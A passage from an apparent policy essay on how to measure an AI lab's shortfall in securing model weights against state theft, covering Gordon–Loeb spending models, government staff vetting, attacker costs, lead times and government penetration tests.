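The same lab, with the same $50 million budget, has a gap of $14 million, $65 million, $124 million or infinity in the top and bottom rows of the table. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the lab and still publish different figures, so a figure means little unless the analyst also gives the target and the assumed state help.

SL5 is defined as stopping "most" top-priority operations, which leaves the target open, because a loose reading of "most" allows almost a 50% chance of theft. A government worried about a model that could automate AI research would presumably want a lower risk. On the loose reading, the lab in the example could reach SL5 alone for another $65 million a year, but if the government wanted the risk at 20%, the lab couldn't get there alone however much it spent.

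A gap can also change when spending doesn't. A lab that spends $174 million a year and has state vetting runs a 20% risk and has no gap. If the government withdrew its help, the risk would rise to 41% and the gap would become infinite, although the lab had cut nothing. If the government instead started vetting staff at the lab that spends $50 million, the lab's gap for a 50% target would fall from $65 million to $14 million without any effort by the lab. An analyst who compared the figures for two years might wrongly credit the lab with the improvement.

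An analyst who leaves out state inputs gets only a lower bound on the gap. Suppose he counts only hacking, as someone pricing a list of technical measures might. He would find that the lab needs $150 million a year to cut the risk to 20%, and would report a gap of $100 million. If the lab then spent the money, its actual chance of theft would be 44%, more than twice the target. The report would still be useful as long as it gave the gap as "at least $100 million".

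### What an attack costs a state

Some analysts ask how much a break-in would cost the attacker. They reason that a lab is safe enough if stealing the weights would cost more than the weights are worth.

Measuring the gap in dollars fails against states because they reuse tools they have already paid for. RAND's example is a flaw that lets a hacker run his own code through the Chrome browser, which an analyst might price at $500,000. One more attack costs far less for a state that already knows how to exploit the flaw.

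Suppose a state has spent $10 million on a hacking tool and used it in many operations. Using it again takes some staff time and carries a small risk that defenders will discover it and make it useless. If that risk is 2%, the expected loss is $200,000. A lab that thinks its defences cost the attacker $10 million has overestimated the cost by a factor of about 50.

States invest large sums beforehand. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that the Pentagon set aside at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and another $2.6 billion for training in 2020. North Korea, a poor country, allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year. That is two to five times what the lab in the example would need for its 20% target with state vetting, and the state spends most of it before choosing a victim.

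Attackers also react to defences. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to the Gordon–Loeb model and finds that the original model's recommended spending is generally too low. A defender may even do best by spending as much as it stands to lose.

The worked example is too optimistic in the same way. Its formula for hacking assumes the foreign service tries equally hard whatever the lab does. A service that found hacking difficult would probably put more effort into recruiting the lab's staff. If that raised the insider risk from 30% to 40%, a lab that spent $174 million without state vetting would face a 49% chance of theft instead of 41%. This is another reason to treat a dollar gap as a minimum.

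### Does everything have a price?

An economist might object that a rich enough lab can always find a substitute for government help. It could let only ten people near the weights, pay each of them $20 million a year so no bribe would tempt them, and have them watch one another. Gordon and Loeb describe an extreme version of this, a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly secure but unusable.

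The objection is partly right. A lab can lower its insider risk by making its model harder to use, and it might reach the 20% target that way. But the main loss would be research that its staff could no longer do. That loss would be greatest for a lab close to automating AI research, which needs wide access to its best model and has the most reason to want SL5. High pay also doesn't protect an employee whose family a foreign government can threaten.

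A lab could also spend money lobbying for government help, which may improve the odds of a favourable decision, but officials still make that decision. Anthropic and OpenAI asked for help more than a year before the White House told agencies to offer it. Nobody could have predicted how much lobbying that would take, so an analyst can't treat the cost of lobbying as the price of state vetting.

### Counting the government's costs

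Another objection is that state inputs cost money too, since the government pays investigators, analysts and FBI agents. Someone measuring the gap could add those costs to the lab's and get a finite total.

This calculation makes sense for a country. If a government check costs $6,000 a person and the lab in the example has 1,000 sensitive staff, state vetting costs $6 million. To reach the 20% target, the lab and the government together need another $130 million in the first year. The lab's own gap is infinite because it can't buy government checks. Congress might find the national figure more useful, since it could both change the law and provide the money.

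The national figure is hard to calculate for anything except vetting. When the FBI investigates a Chinese recruiter, it may protect a lab, a jet-engine maker and a university at once, and there is no obvious way to divide the cost among them. Money also doesn't reliably produce intelligence, and no agency could promise a lab, for a fixed sum, the kind of access the Dutch had to Cozy Bear. A larger budget also wouldn't give the Pentagon's vetting agency the legal authority to investigate lab staff who never handle government secrets.

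### Does this excuse underspending?

A lab's managers could use an infinite gap as an excuse, arguing that there is little point in spending more if no sum is enough.

The example doesn't support them. Without state vetting, the lab that spends $50 million faces a 68% chance of theft. If it spent $150 million, the chance would fall to 44%. It couldn't reach 20%, but it would remove more than a third of its risk. Real labs have a lot of room to improve this way. Ladish thinks commercial incentives might get labs to SL3, and some to SL4, before government help becomes decisive.

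The Gordon–Loeb calculation can also be used to estimate, from a lab's spending, how little it expects to lose from a theft. With the insider risk at 30%, spending $50 million maximises profit only if a theft would cost the lab about $260 million. If a theft would cost $1 billion, the lab should spend $184 million, leaving a 40% risk. A lab that spends $50 million is either making a mistake or expecting other people to bear most of the harm.

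Government help could push that spending in either direction. For a lab that maximises profit and would lose $1 billion, state vetting raises the most profitable level of spending from $184 million to $215 million, and the remaining risk falls from 40% to 15%. Spending rises because hacking defences do more good when a spy is less likely to bypass them. But a lab that only wants to meet a fixed 50% standard would cut its spending from $115 million to $64 million, and the public would be no safer. A government that offers vetting should therefore tighten its security standard at the same time.

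### A fuller report

A better account of a lab's shortfall would have four parts, and only one of them would be in dollars.

| Part | What it might contain for the lab in the example |
|---|---|
| Money | Spends $50 million; needs $115 million for a 50% risk without state vetting, or $64 million with it |
| Missing state inputs | No check of government files on 1,000 sensitive staff, requested in March and not yet answered; no classified warnings, never requested |
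| Lead times | Eight months for a first Top Secret clearance; up to five years for some of the research that SL5 needs |
| Attack tests | Government testers using an employee's login reached the weights in 19 days; the lab has since closed that route |

The dollar estimate should cover only what a lab can buy. It should list building costs separately from yearly costs and include an estimate of lost research time. It should give figures for more than one security target, since a single figure does not show how quickly the cost rises.

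The list of missing state inputs should include, for each one, the agency that could supply it, the private substitute the lab uses meanwhile, and whether the lab has asked for it. This would make the list much harder to use as an excuse, since a lab can't blame the government for refusing help it never requested.

Lead times matter because money often can't shorten them. Ladish cites a RAND estimate that some of the research for SL5 might take as long as five years. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to, but only labs that had prepared their buildings and ordered secure chips years earlier could do that. A lab with a smaller dollar gap could therefore be further from SL5. If two labs wanted SL5 by 2029, one that still had to ask a chip company for new security features would be in more trouble than one that still had to pay for guards,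 even if the guards cost more.

Attack tests would check the other three parts against reality. A lab can hire skilled testers, but Ladish argues that they are much weaker than a state's hackers and can't legally do some things a state would do, such as placing a spy inside the company. Nevo proposes quarterly test attacks by government agencies, which would provide better evidence. Labs would depend on the government for these tests, so a lab that couldn't get them should say so in its report.

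A lab could keep the test results from spies by giving the full version to its board and the government and publishing only the dollar figures, with a short statement of how many state inputs it lacks.

Clean test results would be weak evidence of security for years. Suppose government testers attack the lab four times in a year and fail each time. Even if the testers are as good as the real attacker, the true risk of theft could still be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The lab would need 14 failed attacks in a row, or three and a half years of quarterly tests, to show that its risk was below 20%. A single successful attack would be useful immediately, because it would identify a route that the lab had to close.
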